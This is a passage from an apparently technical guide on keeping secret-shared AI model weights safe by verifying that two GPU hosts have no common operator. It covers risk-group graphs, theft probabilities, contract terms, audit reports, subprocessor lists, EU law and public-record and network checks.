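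| Storage or backup service | Yes, if it holds both shares unencrypted | Encrypt each share with a key the service can't reach |
| Owner | Yes, if one company controls both operators | Reject the pair, but accept a minority investor |
| Site | Only if the same people can open both sets of racks | Find out who holds the keys |
| Power and cooling | No, but both hosts may go down together | Accept |
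| Network carrier | No, if the traffic is encrypted, but both hosts may lose their connection | Encrypt the traffic and accept |
| Chip and server makers | Yes, through flawed or malicious firmware | Accept as unavoidable and keep a record |
| The model owner's own staff | Yes | Accept as unavoidable and limit how many have access |

A parent company that controls both operators can order each of them to hand over its share, but a minority investor can't. Two subsidiaries with separate staff would still protect the weights from a rogue engineer, but not from an instruction by the parent. A model owner who distrusts hosting companies as well as their employees should therefore reject operators under common control.

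Whether two hosts are adequately separate can depend more on who has access to them than on how far apart they are. Hosts in the same building may have racks whose keys are held by different people, while one team may remotely administer hosts in different countries. An owner may be tempted to rely on distance because it is easier to check than access.

The storage row comes from a draft standard by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) for a protocol in which two servers compute statistics on shares of users' data. The IETF (2024) advises against any common dependency that would let a single vendor reassemble the data, such as both servers storing unencrypted shares with the same cloud storage service. The storage company could then read both shares, even if the servers have different operators.

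A shared hardware maker is the hardest overlap to avoid. The model owner can ask for different brands of server at the two hosts, but both will probably contain Nvidia chips. A chip maker that deliberately stole customers' weights would risk its whole business, so an accidental flaw is more likely. Such a flaw could let one intruder into both hosts even if their staff have no connection.

### Overlaps that only cause outages

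On August 7, 2011, a transformer failed in the Citywest area of Dublin and cut power to data centers used by both Amazon and Microsoft. About 100 customers lost power, according to a statement by the utility ESB Networks in The Next Web's *Questions raised around Amazon's 'lightning' claims at Dublin data center* (2011). ESB Networks ruled out lightning within three days, but people often describe the outage as a storm that took down two clouds because early reports blamed lightning.

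Both companies had backup power, but neither system took over smoothly. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains in its *Summary of the Amazon EC2, Amazon EBS, and Amazon RDS Service Event* that a controller failed to connect some of the generators. Almost all the virtual servers in one part of Amazon's Dublin operation lost power. Miller (2011) reported in *Outage in Dublin Knocks Amazon, Microsoft Data Centers Offline* that a surge affected part of Microsoft's backup system and interrupted its online office software.

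A customer who kept one copy of its data with each company in Dublin could have lost access to both. But the failure didn't give anybody at Amazon access to Microsoft's machines, or the reverse. Shares of a model's weights on those two clouds would have been temporarily unavailable but just as secret as before.

Joint outages are also less of a problem for split weights than for ordinary backups. A backup helps because one copy still works when the other fails, but a model split between two hosts stops when either host fails. Sharing a power supply could therefore reduce total downtime, because the model would depend on one supply instead of two. Joint outages matter more if the owner adds a third host so that any two can run the model without the third.

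### Risk groups and dependency graphs

*Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) describes a hypothetical application that stores copies of its data with two cloud companies. Unknown to the developer, both buy their network connections from the same third company, and when that company has a fault, both copies become unreachable. Ford blames "proprietary business relationships" for hiding the link.

Ford also predicted cloud services that would be a "thin veneer" over other services, and called this pure speculation. The white-label GPU clouds now on sale closely fit this description. As a remedy, Ford suggested that cloud companies disclose their dependencies to a trusted outside body, which would graph them and look for shared ones.

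Ford's doctoral student Ennan Zhai built a system along these lines, which he, Ford and two colleagues published in 2014 as *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*. Zhai's *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability Auditing to the Clouds* (2015) gives the fullest account. It centers on the risk group, which Zhai defines as a set of components whose simultaneous failure takes a service down. If a service keeps copies on three servers, its designers expect every risk group to have at least three members. If all three servers connect through one switch, the switch is a risk group of one. Zhai calls a risk group "unexpected" when it is smaller than the designers intended.

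The software builds the graph from the top down:

1. It starts with the event to avoid, which is the failure of the whole service.
2. Below that it puts the failure of each server, joined by an AND gate, because the service stops only if all the servers fail.
3. Below each server it puts network, hardware and software failures, joined by an OR gate, because any one of them stops the server.
4. It continues down to individual disks, software packages and switches. Where a server has two network paths, an AND gate joins them, since both must fail to cut the server off.

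To find the risk groups, the software works up from the bottom, where each component is a group by itself. At an OR gate, it collects all the groups from below. At an AND gate, it combines every group on one side with every group on the other. Finally, it removes any group that contains a smaller risk group, and the groups that remain are called minimal.

In one of Zhai's examples, system E1 depends on components A1 and A2, and system E2 depends on A2 and A3. Taking one component from each system gives {A1, A2}, {A1, A3}, {A2} and {A2, A3}. Since A2 alone can take down both systems, the larger groups that contain it are unnecessary. That leaves two minimal risk groups, {A2} and {A1, A3}.

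The simplest way to rank these groups is by size, which puts {A2} first. The software can also rank them by probability. If A1, A2 and A3 fail with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, then {A2} fails with probability 0.2 and {A1, A3} with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. The chance that both systems go down is 0.2 + 0.03 − 0.006 = 0.224. The subtraction avoids double-counting the cases in which all three components fail. Dividing each group's probability by 0.224 gives its relative importance, about 0.89 for {A2} and 0.13 for {A1, A3}.

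The exact search becomes very slow for large networks. Zhai's faster method decides by coin toss whether each component fails, checks whether the service stops, and repeats this many times. On a simulated network of 4,176 devices, the exact method took 1,046 minutes, while a million rounds of the faster method took 90 minutes and found 92% of the minimal risk groups. A model owner comparing two hosts wouldn't need the faster method. With 20 people, companies and programs on each side, there are at most 400 pairs to consider, and the difficult part is getting an honest list.

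Hidden overlaps were common in Zhai's tests, even without secret contracts. In a model of a real data center's network, there were 190 ways to put two copies of a service on different racks, and only 27 (14%) had no unexpected risk group. Zhai also ran a storage service on two virtual machines in a small laboratory cloud. The audit showed that the cloud's placement software had put both on the same physical server, because it chose from the least busy machines. Both tests were done inside single networks, so they don't measure how often two GPU hosts share an operator.

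### What changes when the harm is theft

Zhai designed the system to prevent outages, and its prototype collects information about networks, hardware and software. The prototype leaves out power supplies, because Zhai found no systematic way to collect that data with widely available tools. It also leaves out staff and owners, who matter most to a model owner. For protecting weights, a risk group is a set of people, companies or components that, if compromised together, would expose all the shares needed to rebuild the weights. The graph's top event becomes "somebody has both shares", and a component belongs in the graph only if controlling it would help someone read a share.

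Spare parts increase the risk of theft in this version of the graph. If a host stores a share on two disks, an outage requires both disks to fail, but a thief needs to copy only one. The AND gate between the disks therefore becomes an OR gate. Extra administrators, backups and support contractors also make a service more reliable but give thieves more ways in. Zhai describes a simplified graph in which every AND gate below the top becomes an OR gate. This graph is usually the better starting point for theft, though it exaggerates the risk of outages because it leaves out the benefit of spare parts.

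The exceptions are controls that actually require two people. If nobody can enter a server room alone, a dishonest technician needs an accomplice, and an AND gate is correct. The owner should check the entry records before drawing that gate. Swiss voting rules require a second person to know of any access to a control component, but Adamiste found only one name in the logs for the latest physical work on these components.

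The probability of theft is also harder to estimate than the probability of device failure. Zhai can estimate a device's chance of failure from the fraction of time it has been out of order. Nobody has comparable records of hosting staff stealing model weights, and successful thefts may go unnoticed. Disks also fail more or less at random, while thieves choose the easiest route. Ranking risk groups by size is cruder than ranking them by probability, but it doesn't require estimating those probabilities.

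An outage happens only if the components are down at the same moment, but a thief can copy one share in March and the other in November, provided the shares haven't changed in between. The owner can prevent this by regularly adding a new random number to one share and subtracting it from the other. The weight stays the same, but an old share can't be combined with a new one to recover it.

### A two-host example

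Suppose a model owner rents from two invented hosts, Alder and Birch. The owner believes that each runs its own machines, in a building that belongs to a different landlord. Either a host's administrators or its landlord's technicians could reach its share. Combining the two sides gives four risk groups:

- Alder's administrators and Birch's administrators
- Alder's administrators and Birch's landlord
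- Alder's landlord and Birch's administrators
- Alder's landlord and Birch's landlord

Each group has two members, as the owner intended. But if both hosts actually rent their machines from a third company, Cedar, whose staff administer the machines, then Cedar replaces both sets of administrators and the first group becomes {Cedar}. The next two groups also contain Cedar, so they are no longer minimal. The remaining risk groups are {Cedar} and {Alder's landlord, Birch's landlord}, and the smallest now has one member instead of two.

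The owner could have visited both buildings, confirmed that they had different landlords, and noticed nothing wrong. Cedar might answer that separate teams look after the two sites. That would help, but whoever runs Cedar's login system could probably give one person access to both, so the login system would be a risk group of one.

### How much a hidden operator adds to the risk

Suppose there is a 2% chance in a given year that a thief, from inside or outside the company, steals an operator's share. This figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured it for GPU hosting. If the two operators are separate and their compromises are unrelated, the chance that both shares leak in the same year is 0.02² = 0.0004, or one in 2,500.

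Let q be the chance that the two hosts secretly have a common operator, and set it at 0.1. In that case a single compromise is enough to expose both shares, so the total chance is:

qp + (1 − q)p² = 0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.0004 = 0.002 + 0.00036 = 0.00236

This is about six times the risk with hosts known to be separate, but still much lower than the 2% risk of leaving the whole model with one operator. Splitting the weights therefore helps even when the owner isn't certain the hosts are separate. About 85% of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the hosts secretly share an operator.

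| Chance of a hidden common operator (q) | Chance that both shares leak in a year | Compared with separate hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | 1 × |
| 0.01 | 0.0006 | 1.5 × |
| 0.02 | 0.0008 | 2 × |
| 0.1 | 0.00236 | 5.9 × |
| 0.5 | 0.0102 | 25.5 × |
| 1 | 0.02 | 50 × |

Let q be the probability that one operator secretly runs both hosts, and p the probability that any one operator is compromised. A hidden shared operator then adds qp to the risk that both hosts are compromised, while two unrelated compromises add (1 − q)p². The hidden operator is the larger risk when q is greater than p/(1 + p), which is about 2% when p is 0.02. The owner would therefore have to be about 98% sure that the operators are separate before unrelated compromises became the larger risk.

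Better security at each host means that q must be lower. If p is only 0.001, the threshold for q falls to about 0.001. If q is still 0.1, the total risk is about 0.0001, which is lower than before but roughly 100 times the risk with truly separate hosts. An owner who has chosen two very careful operators therefore gains more, relative to the remaining risk, from checking that they are separate.

The p² estimate may be too high for separate hosts, because unrelated thieves who each steal one share can't rebuild the weights unless they find each other. It may also be too low, because one flaw in software that both hosts use could let the same intruder into both. A one-in-2,500 chance of this each year would roughly double the risk for separate hosts. The risk also builds up if the owner never replaces the shares. Over three years, the chance that two separate operators both leak their shares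 is about 0.0035, nearly three times the 0.0012 chance that both leak within the same calendar year.

### Pass or fail criteria

A pair of hosts passes only if the model owner has evidence for every point below. If either host refuses to answer, the pair fails, because a host with a hidden operator has the most reason to refuse.

1. The owner can name the company that runs the machines at each host, including any supplier's supplier, and the two companies are different.
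2. No privileged staff have access at both hosts. This includes contractors, landlords' technicians and software suppliers' support engineers.
3. Nobody outside the model owner can grant the same person access at both hosts, for example through a common login system.
4. No outside supplier can install software at both hosts without each host's approval.
5. No company controls both operators.
6. No storage, backup or key-management service can read both shares.
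7. Every minimal risk group has at least two members, apart from exceptions that the owner wrote down before checking, such as the chip maker and the owner's own deployment team.
8. Both hosts agree to report a change of operator, controlling owner or privileged supplier before it takes effect, and the owner repeats the affected checks.

The last criterion is needed because a passing result can become outdated. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) criticizes audits done only before a service starts, including those by Zhai's system, because later updates to the network or software can introduce new common dependencies. It proposes checking again at each important change, which for a model owner would include a merger between the operators.

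## Tracing the operator through contracts, audit reports and public records

A model owner first needs the name of the company that runs each host's machines, and the quickest way to get it is to ask the host. The owner then writes the answer into the contract and compares it with records that the host didn't produce for this customer. This order helps because a host that has to sign its answer has a reason to check with its own supplier first, and the owner can search public records much faster with a company name and an address.

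### Questions for each host

"Who operates your servers?" is an ambiguous question, because one company may run the building and another the machines. Nebius supplies GPUs to Microsoft at a site in Vineland, New Jersey. Its web page for local residents describes the facility as "operated and owned by DataOne" and Nebius as the tenant, "operating server racks and GPU clusters".

CoreWeave's annual report uses "operate" and "operation" for both infrastructure and the data centers that house it. The company offers to operate the infrastructure for its customers, but warns investors that it leases or licenses its data centers and does "not control the operation of these third-party facilities".

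The owner can avoid this confusion by asking about one layer at a time. *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) similarly advises people who follow the industry to ask which layer each company in a data center story owns. A model owner also has to ask who can log in to the hosts and who has physical access to them.

The answers can differ from site to site. CoreWeave has relied on other companies' buildings but is developing its own data center in Kenilworth, New Jersey, through a joint venture. The owner should repeat the questions for every site where the host might keep the share or a backup.

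| Layer | What to ask | Records that could contradict the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Building | What is the street address? Who leases the hall, from whom, and who issues the badges? | Planning files, property registers, the landlord's press releases |
| GPUs and servers | Which legal entity owns them? Who repairs them? | Annual reports, lenders' public filings |
| Remote-management controllers | Who holds the passwords, and who can reset them? | The access controls in an audit report |
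| Operating system, hypervisor and scheduling software | Which company employs each person with administrator access? | Audit reports, subprocessor lists |
| Storage, backups and keys | Who stores copies, and who can decrypt them? | Subprocessor lists |
| All of these | Which answers came from a supplier, and did the supplier give them in writing? | The supplier's own lists and filings |

Open questions work better than yes-or-no ones. If the owner asks Alder, the invented host from the earlier example, whether Cedar runs its machines, Alder learns something about the owner's other host. Alder could also truthfully say no if one of Cedar's sister companies runs them. The owner should ask for full legal names and registration numbers, since brands and trading names are easy to confuse.

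"We don't know" is an acceptable first answer. It means that the host has to put the same questions to its supplier.

### Contract terms that reach the operator

Once the host has answered, the contract should turn its answers into promises. These terms matter most:

1. The contract lists each site and each company that owns, houses or administers the machines. The host may not keep the share anywhere else.
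2. The host may not sublease the work or change any listed company without the owner's written consent. Silence counts as a refusal.
3. The host puts the same duties into its contract with its supplier, and the supplier does the same with its own suppliers.
4. The host gives notice before it moves the share to other machines or gives other staff access. The notice is long enough for the owner to delete the share first.
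5. The owner or its auditor may inspect the sites and access records of every listed company.
6. If the host breaks any of these promises, the owner may stop the service immediately, pay nothing further and claim a sum that the contract fixes in advance.

Cloud companies usually notify customers of new suppliers rather than ask for their consent. CoreWeave promises to update its list of certain suppliers at least 30 days before it engages a new one. Under Nscale's *Sub-processors* (2026), the company may add or replace a supplier where necessary "to provide, secure or improve its services", and any right to object depends on a separate agreement. Notice has some value even without a veto, because 30 days is probably enough time to delete a share and move it elsewhere. But these promises cover only suppliers that handle personal data, which may exclude a landlord or repair company.

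Hosts also like to be free to move a customer's work in an emergency. This is sensible for ordinary work, because the customer wants the service to continue. But the owner of secret weights should prefer an outage to an unplanned move of a share of those weights onto another company's machines. The contract has to state this explicitly, because the host's automatic systems will normally move the work to keep it running.

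The terms about suppliers are the hardest to enforce, because a contract normally binds only the companies that sign it. CoreWeave requires its colocation providers to comply with two security standards, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, throughout their contracts, and also sets terms on security controls and incident reporting. The providers owe those duties to CoreWeave, so its customers usually can't enforce them. The model owner can ask the operator to sign a short, direct agreement covering inspection and notice. A large operator with many tenants may refuse, and then the owner has to rely on the host to inspect the building and share the results.

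A host's lawyers will often try to limit these promises to what the host knows. An honest host could then keep its promise even if its supplier rents from somebody else without telling it. The owner should ask for a promise that holds regardless of what the host knew or, failing that, for a duty to ask every supplier once a year.

### Why damages can't recover leaked weights

Most remedies in hosting contracts deal with delays and outages. Microsoft's contract with Nebius is typical, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal*, a summary of the annual report Nebius filed in April 2026. If Nebius misses delivery dates or uptime targets, Microsoft can claim service credits or cancel part of the order. These remedies make sense because the customer can buy the missing GPU time elsewhere.

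The owner can't make leaked weights secret again. A court can order a known thief to delete a copy, but it can't reach copies held by people nobody has identified. Unlike a stolen password, stolen weights keep working after the owner replaces them with a new model. Compensation is a poor substitute, partly because cloud contracts commonly cap the host's liability at about a year's fees. If an owner pays a host $10 million a year and loses weights that cost $1 billion to develop, the owner can recover at most 1% of that cost under such a cap. The owner also has to prove that the leak came from that host, and an administrator who reads a server's memory may leave no evidence.

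The contract is therefore most useful before any theft. It gives the host a reason to find out who its suppliers are and lets the owner leave as soon as it discovers a common operator, without proving that anyone copied anything.

### How to read a SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report is an accounting firm's report on a host's security controls, using criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Hosts usually share it under a confidentiality agreement. A Type 1 report covers how the host designed its controls as of one date. A Type 2 report is the one to ask for because it also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

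The system description is the most useful part of an audit report for finding an operator. The host's managers write it, and the auditor checks it. It explains how the report treats subservice organizations, the suppliers whose controls the host relies on to meet the criteria. The auditor tests a supplier's controls only if the host includes that supplier in the report. Hosts carve suppliers out much more often, because including one requires its cooperation. The auditor then tests only the host's own controls, including how it monitors the supplier.

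Suppose Alder rents its machines from Cedar and carves Cedar out of its audit. Alder could receive a clean report even though the auditor tested nothing that Cedar's staff do. The report might not even name Cedar, since some descriptions mention only "a third-party data center provider".

The description still contains a clue to what the supplier does, because it lists the controls that the host expects each carved-out supplier to have, usually next to the criteria they help to meet. A supplier responsible only for criterion CC6.4, which covers physical access to facilities, is probably a landlord. A supplier with duties under CC6.1 to CC6.3, which cover logins and access rights, probably has administrators who can reach the systems. The owner can then ask for the supplier's own SOC 2 report and read it in the same way.

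The owner should also check which legal entity, services and sites the description covers, because a host may have had only one product or region audited. The dates matter too, because hosts often cover the months since the audit with a "bridge letter", in which the managers state that nothing important has changed. The auditor doesn't test that statement.

Even a careful reader can miss an operator, because a host that considers its own monitoring of a supplier sufficient may class that supplier as an ordinary vendor and leave it out of the list of subservice organizations. An auditor also reports on one host at a time, so Alder and Birch could both carve out Cedar without either auditor noticing the overlap.

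### The scope of an ISO 27001 certificate

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The important part of a certificate is its scope, which gives the legal entity, activities and addresses it covers. A certificate for "cloud services managed from the London office" may not cover any of the halls that contain GPUs. The owner should compare the addresses with the sites in the contract and ask the certification body whether the certificate is still valid.

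The host also has a Statement of Applicability, which lists the standard's security controls and gives a reason for leaving any of them out. The 2022 edition has 93 controls, including several on suppliers and on physical entry. If the host explains that its landlord handles physical entry, the owner knows whose certificate to ask for next. A valid certificate is evidence that a company has a system for managing security, but it doesn't identify the people who can log in to a server.

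### What subprocessor lists leave out

A subprocessor is a company that a service provider uses to handle personal data on its customers' behalf. Many cloud and AI companies publish lists of their subprocessors to comply with privacy law, and anyone can read these lists without signing a contract. The lists are useful for identifying software suppliers, but much less so for finding out who has physical access to a server.

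Nebius's fairly detailed list, dated March 11, 2026, contains nine companies in the Nebius group and eight outside suppliers, such as Stripe for payments and Slack for customer support. It omits DataOne, which Nebius names as Vineland's owner on its page for neighbors. It also omits Equinix, whose PA10 building in Paris houses Nebius GPUs, according to Converge Digest's *Nebius Inks $17.4B Deal with Microsoft for AI Infrastructure*.

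These omissions don't necessarily break any rule. Nebius's data processing terms define a subprocessor as another processor that Nebius engages to process customers' personal data, and a landlord that supplies space and power can argue that it processes no data. Nscale says explicitly that data center providers may have controlled physical access to its infrastructure but no "routine logical access" to customers' personal data. Physical access is enough for a model owner to count the landlord as part of a risk group, and the word "routine" leaves open whether the landlord could get logical access in an emergency.

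Nebius's list is more informative about staff. It shows that group companies in the Czech Republic, Germany, Serbia and elsewhere provide "Service Maintenance Support". The owner can ask whether those companies' employees have administrator access to the machines that would hold the share.

OpenAI's list of July 9, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026) names the companies that supply its computing power. Amazon and Cerebras now appear on it beside the four cloud suppliers mentioned earlier. But the list doesn't include addresses, landlords or the suppliers' own suppliers. For example, it shows Microsoft processing data in Norway, where Microsoft has its own data centers and also rents from Nscale, so a reader can't tell which of those machines OpenAI uses.

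OpenAI's list covers customers' data, not OpenAI's own models. A company that trained a model or stored a backup of its weights without handling customers' data would have no reason to appear on it. Other companies' lists have the same gap, which matters a great deal to an owner concerned mainly with the weights.

In January 2026, CoreWeave listed only Backblaze, Flexify and Microsoft, all in the United States. It listed no landlords and didn't explain what each supplier did. Leaving out the purpose makes lists hard to compare. Nebius and OpenAI also list Microsoft, but Nebius uses it for office software and security monitoring, while OpenAI uses it for cloud infrastructure. An owner who doesn't know what a supplier does could mistake an email supplier for a common operator, or miss a real one.

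Some lists do give a direct answer, as Cloudflare's does. Marimo makes programming tools, and its *Subprocessors* (2026) names CoreWeave as the company that runs its customers' programs. CoreWeave owns Marimo, so neither company has a reason to hide the arrangement from the other's customers.

### GDPR Article 28

Subprocessor lists exist largely because of Article 28 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It applies when a company, the controller, has another company, the processor, handle personal data for it. The processor needs the controller's written authorization before it hires a third company, a subprocessor, to do some of that work. The controller can authorize one specific company or give a general authorization, in which case the processor must announce changes so that the controller can object.

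The processor must also bind the subprocessor by contract to the same data protection duties, and it stays fully liable to the controller if the subprocessor fails. The processor must allow audits and inspections by the controller or an auditor the controller chooses. In 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, added that controllers should have the name, address and contact person of every subprocessor readily available, including those further down the chain. Apart from the general authorization, these rules are a good model for a hosting contract.

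Article 28 binds companies in the EU, and companies elsewhere that serve people in the EU or monitor their behavior. It covers only personal data. It is uncertain whether a model's weights count, because the Board has said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. But users' prompts often contain personal data, so an owner who serves European users from split weights may be able to use Article 28 to learn who processes the prompts, and therefore whose machines hold the shares.

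A host could object that it doesn't handle personal data because it receives only a random-looking share of each prompt. The EU's Court of Justice held in September 2025 that coded data isn't always personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone from it. That ruling would help a host that is run separately, but not a common operator, which has both shares and can rebuild the prompt. However, a host that doesn't know about the common operator would make the same objection in good faith.

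Article 28 could thus give the owner the names of both operators. It doesn't require anyone to compare them.

### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) deals with overlaps between suppliers. It has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies in the EU since January 17, 2025, and it lets EU authorities supervise technology suppliers that they designate as critical. A model owner outside finance has no duties under DORA and can't use it to demand information from a host, but can copy its method.

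Each financial company keeps a register of its contracts for technology services. For services that support a critical or important function, the register also covers the chain of subcontractors, down to those whose failure would harm the security or continuity of the service. The direct supplier has rank 1, its subcontractor has rank 2, and so on. The company enters an identification code for each supplier and for that supplier's ultimate parent.

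Suppose a bank rents GPUs from both Alder and Birch for such a function. If both hosts disclose Cedar, a simple search finds the same code in both chains. DORA also requires the bank to consider, before signing, whether it would have several contracts with the same supplier or with "closely connected" suppliers.

A further regulation from 2025 covers subcontracting for these functions. The supplier must tell the bank in advance about important changes to its subcontractors, and may make them only if the bank approves or doesn't object in time. If the supplier makes them anyway, the bank may end the contract. The EU's financial supervisors had also wanted banks to monitor the whole chain of subcontractors, but the European Commission left this out because it decided that the requirement went beyond the law.

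Under DORA, a bank could find out that two hosts share an operator, provided that both hosts tell the truth and know their own suppliers. The registers go to regulators, so the public couldn't use them to find this out. The contract also has to name only the regions or countries where the work takes place, which is less precise than a model owner needs.

An owner can build a small version of the register in a spreadsheet. Each row lists one company, its registration number, its ultimate parent, the host it serves and what it can reach. Any registration number or parent that appears under both hosts needs an explanation.

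### Tracing one site in New Jersey

Microsoft's chain of suppliers at Vineland, outlined earlier from a news report, is a good test of public records because several companies have published information about the site. The trace starts with the annual report Nebius filed on April 30, 2026. According to The Energy Mag's summary, Nebius is providing Microsoft with dedicated GPU capacity at Vineland in nine stages, under a contract that runs until 2031. It delivered the first stage in November 2025 and the second in February 2026. The filing connects the brand, Microsoft, to a supplier and a site.

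The next step is to find out who owns the GPUs. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026), an entry in a research group's database of data centers, lists Nebius as the owner of the chips and Microsoft as their likely user. Nebius's page for neighbors names DataOne as the owner of the building and a local firm, Northeast Precast, as the builder. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Dips Premarket* also names DataOne, as the developer, and reports that the Vineland Planning Board approved a second phase of 600,000 square feet.

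| Layer at Vineland | Company | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | Microsoft | Whether any Azure customer's work runs there |
| GPUs | Nebius | Whether a lender or leasing company has rights over them |
| Server administration | Nebius, and possibly Microsoft | Who holds the passwords to the operating systems and management controllers |
| Building | DataOne | Who can enter the halls that contain the servers |

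These records aren't fully independent. Epoch AI's sources include statements by Nebius and DataOne's chief executive, so if those were wrong about ownership, its entry probably would be too. Its satellite images are better evidence of when the site opened. They show that cooling equipment for the second half of the first 50-megawatt phase was still missing in mid-December 2025, but that there was enough for the whole phase by April 2026. This fits Nebius's account of one delivery in November and another in February. The images can't show who employs the people inside. Nebius expects about 200 permanent jobs on the site but doesn't say how many will be with Nebius, DataOne or other companies.

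An owner who put one share with Azure and the other with Nebius could have both on Nebius's machines at Vineland. Any written commitment from Microsoft about where it keeps the Azure share should therefore exclude every site where Nebius supplies the machines.

A model owner who started with Azure's website wouldn't have found Vineland so easily. A local campaigner told Tom's Hardware that even people living near the site learned the project was a data center only after the Microsoft deal became public, when construction had already begun (*Microsoft-backed AI data center faces backlash over alleged unpermitted gas turbines*).

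The method works best for very large contracts. Nebius had to tell investors about Vineland because Microsoft had committed up to $17.4 billion, but a customer who rents a few servers is unlikely to find its contract in an annual report. CoreWeave's annual report is less helpful on individual sites because its properties section lists only the countries where it leases data center space: the United States, the United Kingdom, Spain, Sweden and Norway. OpenAI lists the same five countries for CoreWeave, which suggests that both documents are accurate but doesn't identify any building.

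Landlords sometimes disclose who leases their data centers, because they like to announce large tenants. Kao Data (2026) announced a ten-year, 22-megawatt deal with Nebius at its campus in Harlow, England. Two months later, Vantage Data Centers announced that Nebius would lease capacity in Newport, Wales. If Nebius told a model owner that it owned the building housing its British machines, the model owner could use these announcements to question that claim.

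For smaller sites, other useful records are property registers, which often show who owns the building, and public records of lenders' claims on equipment. In the United States, lenders file notices of these claims, and a notice that covers GPUs may show which subsidiary owns them. Britain's company register has a similar list of charges over a company's assets.

### How the paper trail can fail

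Confidentiality clauses may forbid a reseller to name its supplier and the supplier to name the reseller. Public companies can also redact parts of the contracts they file with regulators. The model owner can ask both companies to waive the clauses for this one fact, or to disclose the operator's name to an independent lawyer who reports only whether the two hosts have the same operator. If they refuse, the pair of hosts fails the check, even though the refusal may have an innocent explanation.

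Suppliers carved out of an audit report have suppliers of their own. Digital Realty, one of the largest data center landlords, names AMAG as a supplier for badge access and security monitoring, and Asura Group for physical security in Croatia. A host's audit report could carve out Digital Realty, and an owner who stopped there would not learn which companies help control the doors. Two hosts with different landlords might still depend on the same security contractor, which matters if its staff can open both hosts' racks.

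Related companies can have names that don't show the connection, even when nobody intends to hide it. Nebius lists Tech Hub IL and EdTech Plus Tech as companies in its group. If two hosts gave those names for their administrators, an owner who compared only names would see two unrelated firms. A company that wanted to hide a connection could set up a shell company, which has a name and a registration number but little business of its own. The owner should look up the parent companies, though this has become harder in some places. The EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to registers of companies' ultimate owners in 2022, and the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting theirs in 2025.

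Lists also go out of date. Nebius published its list before the deals in Harlow and Newport, so the list would have needed an update even if it had included landlords. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Nebius removed one Serbian group company and added others in Britain and Israel. Nebius keeps old versions online and summarizes the changes, but an owner who relied on a saved copy of the October list would have the wrong set of support companies by March. The owner should note the date of every document and ask the host what has changed since.

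The most common problem may be that a seller doesn't know who runs the servers. A small brand that buys capacity through a wholesale marketplace knows the marketplace and perhaps the data center's location, but it may not know that the hardware owner has hired another company to run the machines. Its answers would then be truthful but wrong. The model owner can reduce this risk by following the chain of suppliers until it reaches a company that confirms in writing that it owns the machines and employs everyone who administers them.

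The more often the checks would catch a common operator, the more a clean result should reassure the owner. Suppose the owner starts with a 10% chance that the two hosts share an operator, as in the earlier example, and that hosts with different operators always pass. If the checks would catch half of all common operators, a clean result lowers the chance to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9), or about 5%. If they would catch 80%, it falls to about 2%. If each operator has a 2% yearly chance of theft, the checks would have to catch about 82% of common operators before two unrelated thefts became more likely than one theft at a hidden common operator.

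Nobody has measured the real figure for GPU hosts. More documents may raise it less than the owner expects, because a host's answers, its subprocessor list and the description in its SOC 2 report all come from the same people. If those people don't know about Cedar, all three will leave it out. A landlord's announcement or a lender's filing is more useful than another document from the host, because somebody else wrote it for a different purpose.

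## Testing network, location and machine identity

Most documents about a host come from the host or its business partners, but the model owner can also run its own tests on the machines it rents. It can look up the network a machine uses, work out how far away the machine can be, and read its processor's identity. The owner should first run these tests with dummy data, before it sends a share. It should then repeat them on the machines that hold the share, because a host could put new customers on its own machines and move them to a supplier's later.

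### Whose network the machine uses

A machine communicates over the internet through a numerical address. Regional registries assign addresses in blocks and publish each block's holder, which the model owner can look up in a few seconds. The internet is made up of many separately run networks, called autonomous systems, each of which announces the address blocks it can deliver traffic to. Routing records identify the network that announces a block, which gives the model owner a second name. The model owner can also run traceroute, which lists the routers between two computers.

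These sources are most useful when they point to different companies. Suppose the registry lists an address as held by Alder, one of the invented hosts, but Cedar's network announces it. If the last routers before the machine also belong to Cedar, Cedar at least carries Alder's traffic and may well run the machine. Resellers that don't try to hide are easier to spot. In the SemiAnalysis survey, the registry lookup alone exposed several.

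The address where the owner logs in may belong to a gateway instead of the rented machine. The owner should therefore also connect from the machine to a server the owner controls and look up the address that connection comes from.

Higashi's *Direct, marketplace or reseller* describes how viabandwidth, an online directory of GPU clouds, uses such records to classify sellers. The directory labels a seller "direct" only if the seller's own brand holds a network number, that network announces a meaningful number of addresses, and independent records show the seller in at least one physical data center. It labels a seller "reseller" if the seller's addresses belong to a hyperscaler or its website names the supplier. If the evidence is weak, it labels the seller "pending".

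This is a reasonable first check on a company, but it doesn't test any particular machine. Alder could meet all the conditions for "direct" with one small hall of its own and still supply the model owner with a server rented from Cedar. Higashi acknowledges that some direct operators resell a hyperscaler's capacity when their own runs out. The rule for resellers also relies on hyperscalers' addresses, so it could miss a seller that rents from a neocloud. A model owner should apply the same checks to the address of every machine it rents.

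The next step is to compare the two hosts. In *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018) studied VPN services, which send customers' internet traffic through servers in other places. They found 20 servers that belonged to one company, used one network and had addresses in the same block of 256, and concluded that all 20 were almost certainly in one data center. If two hosting brands have addresses in the same small block, there is good reason to suspect that one operator runs both. A shared network number is weaker evidence, because one carrier can announce addresses for many unrelated customers.

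A host can hide its supplier in several ways. It can get its own block of addresses and have the supplier's network route traffic to it, as many clouds allow. The registry then shows only the host's name, and sometimes the routing records do too. The host can also run a gateway in its own building and send everything through an encrypted tunnel to the supplier's machine. Both lookups would then lead to the gateway, and traceroute wouldn't show the routers that the tunnel crosses.

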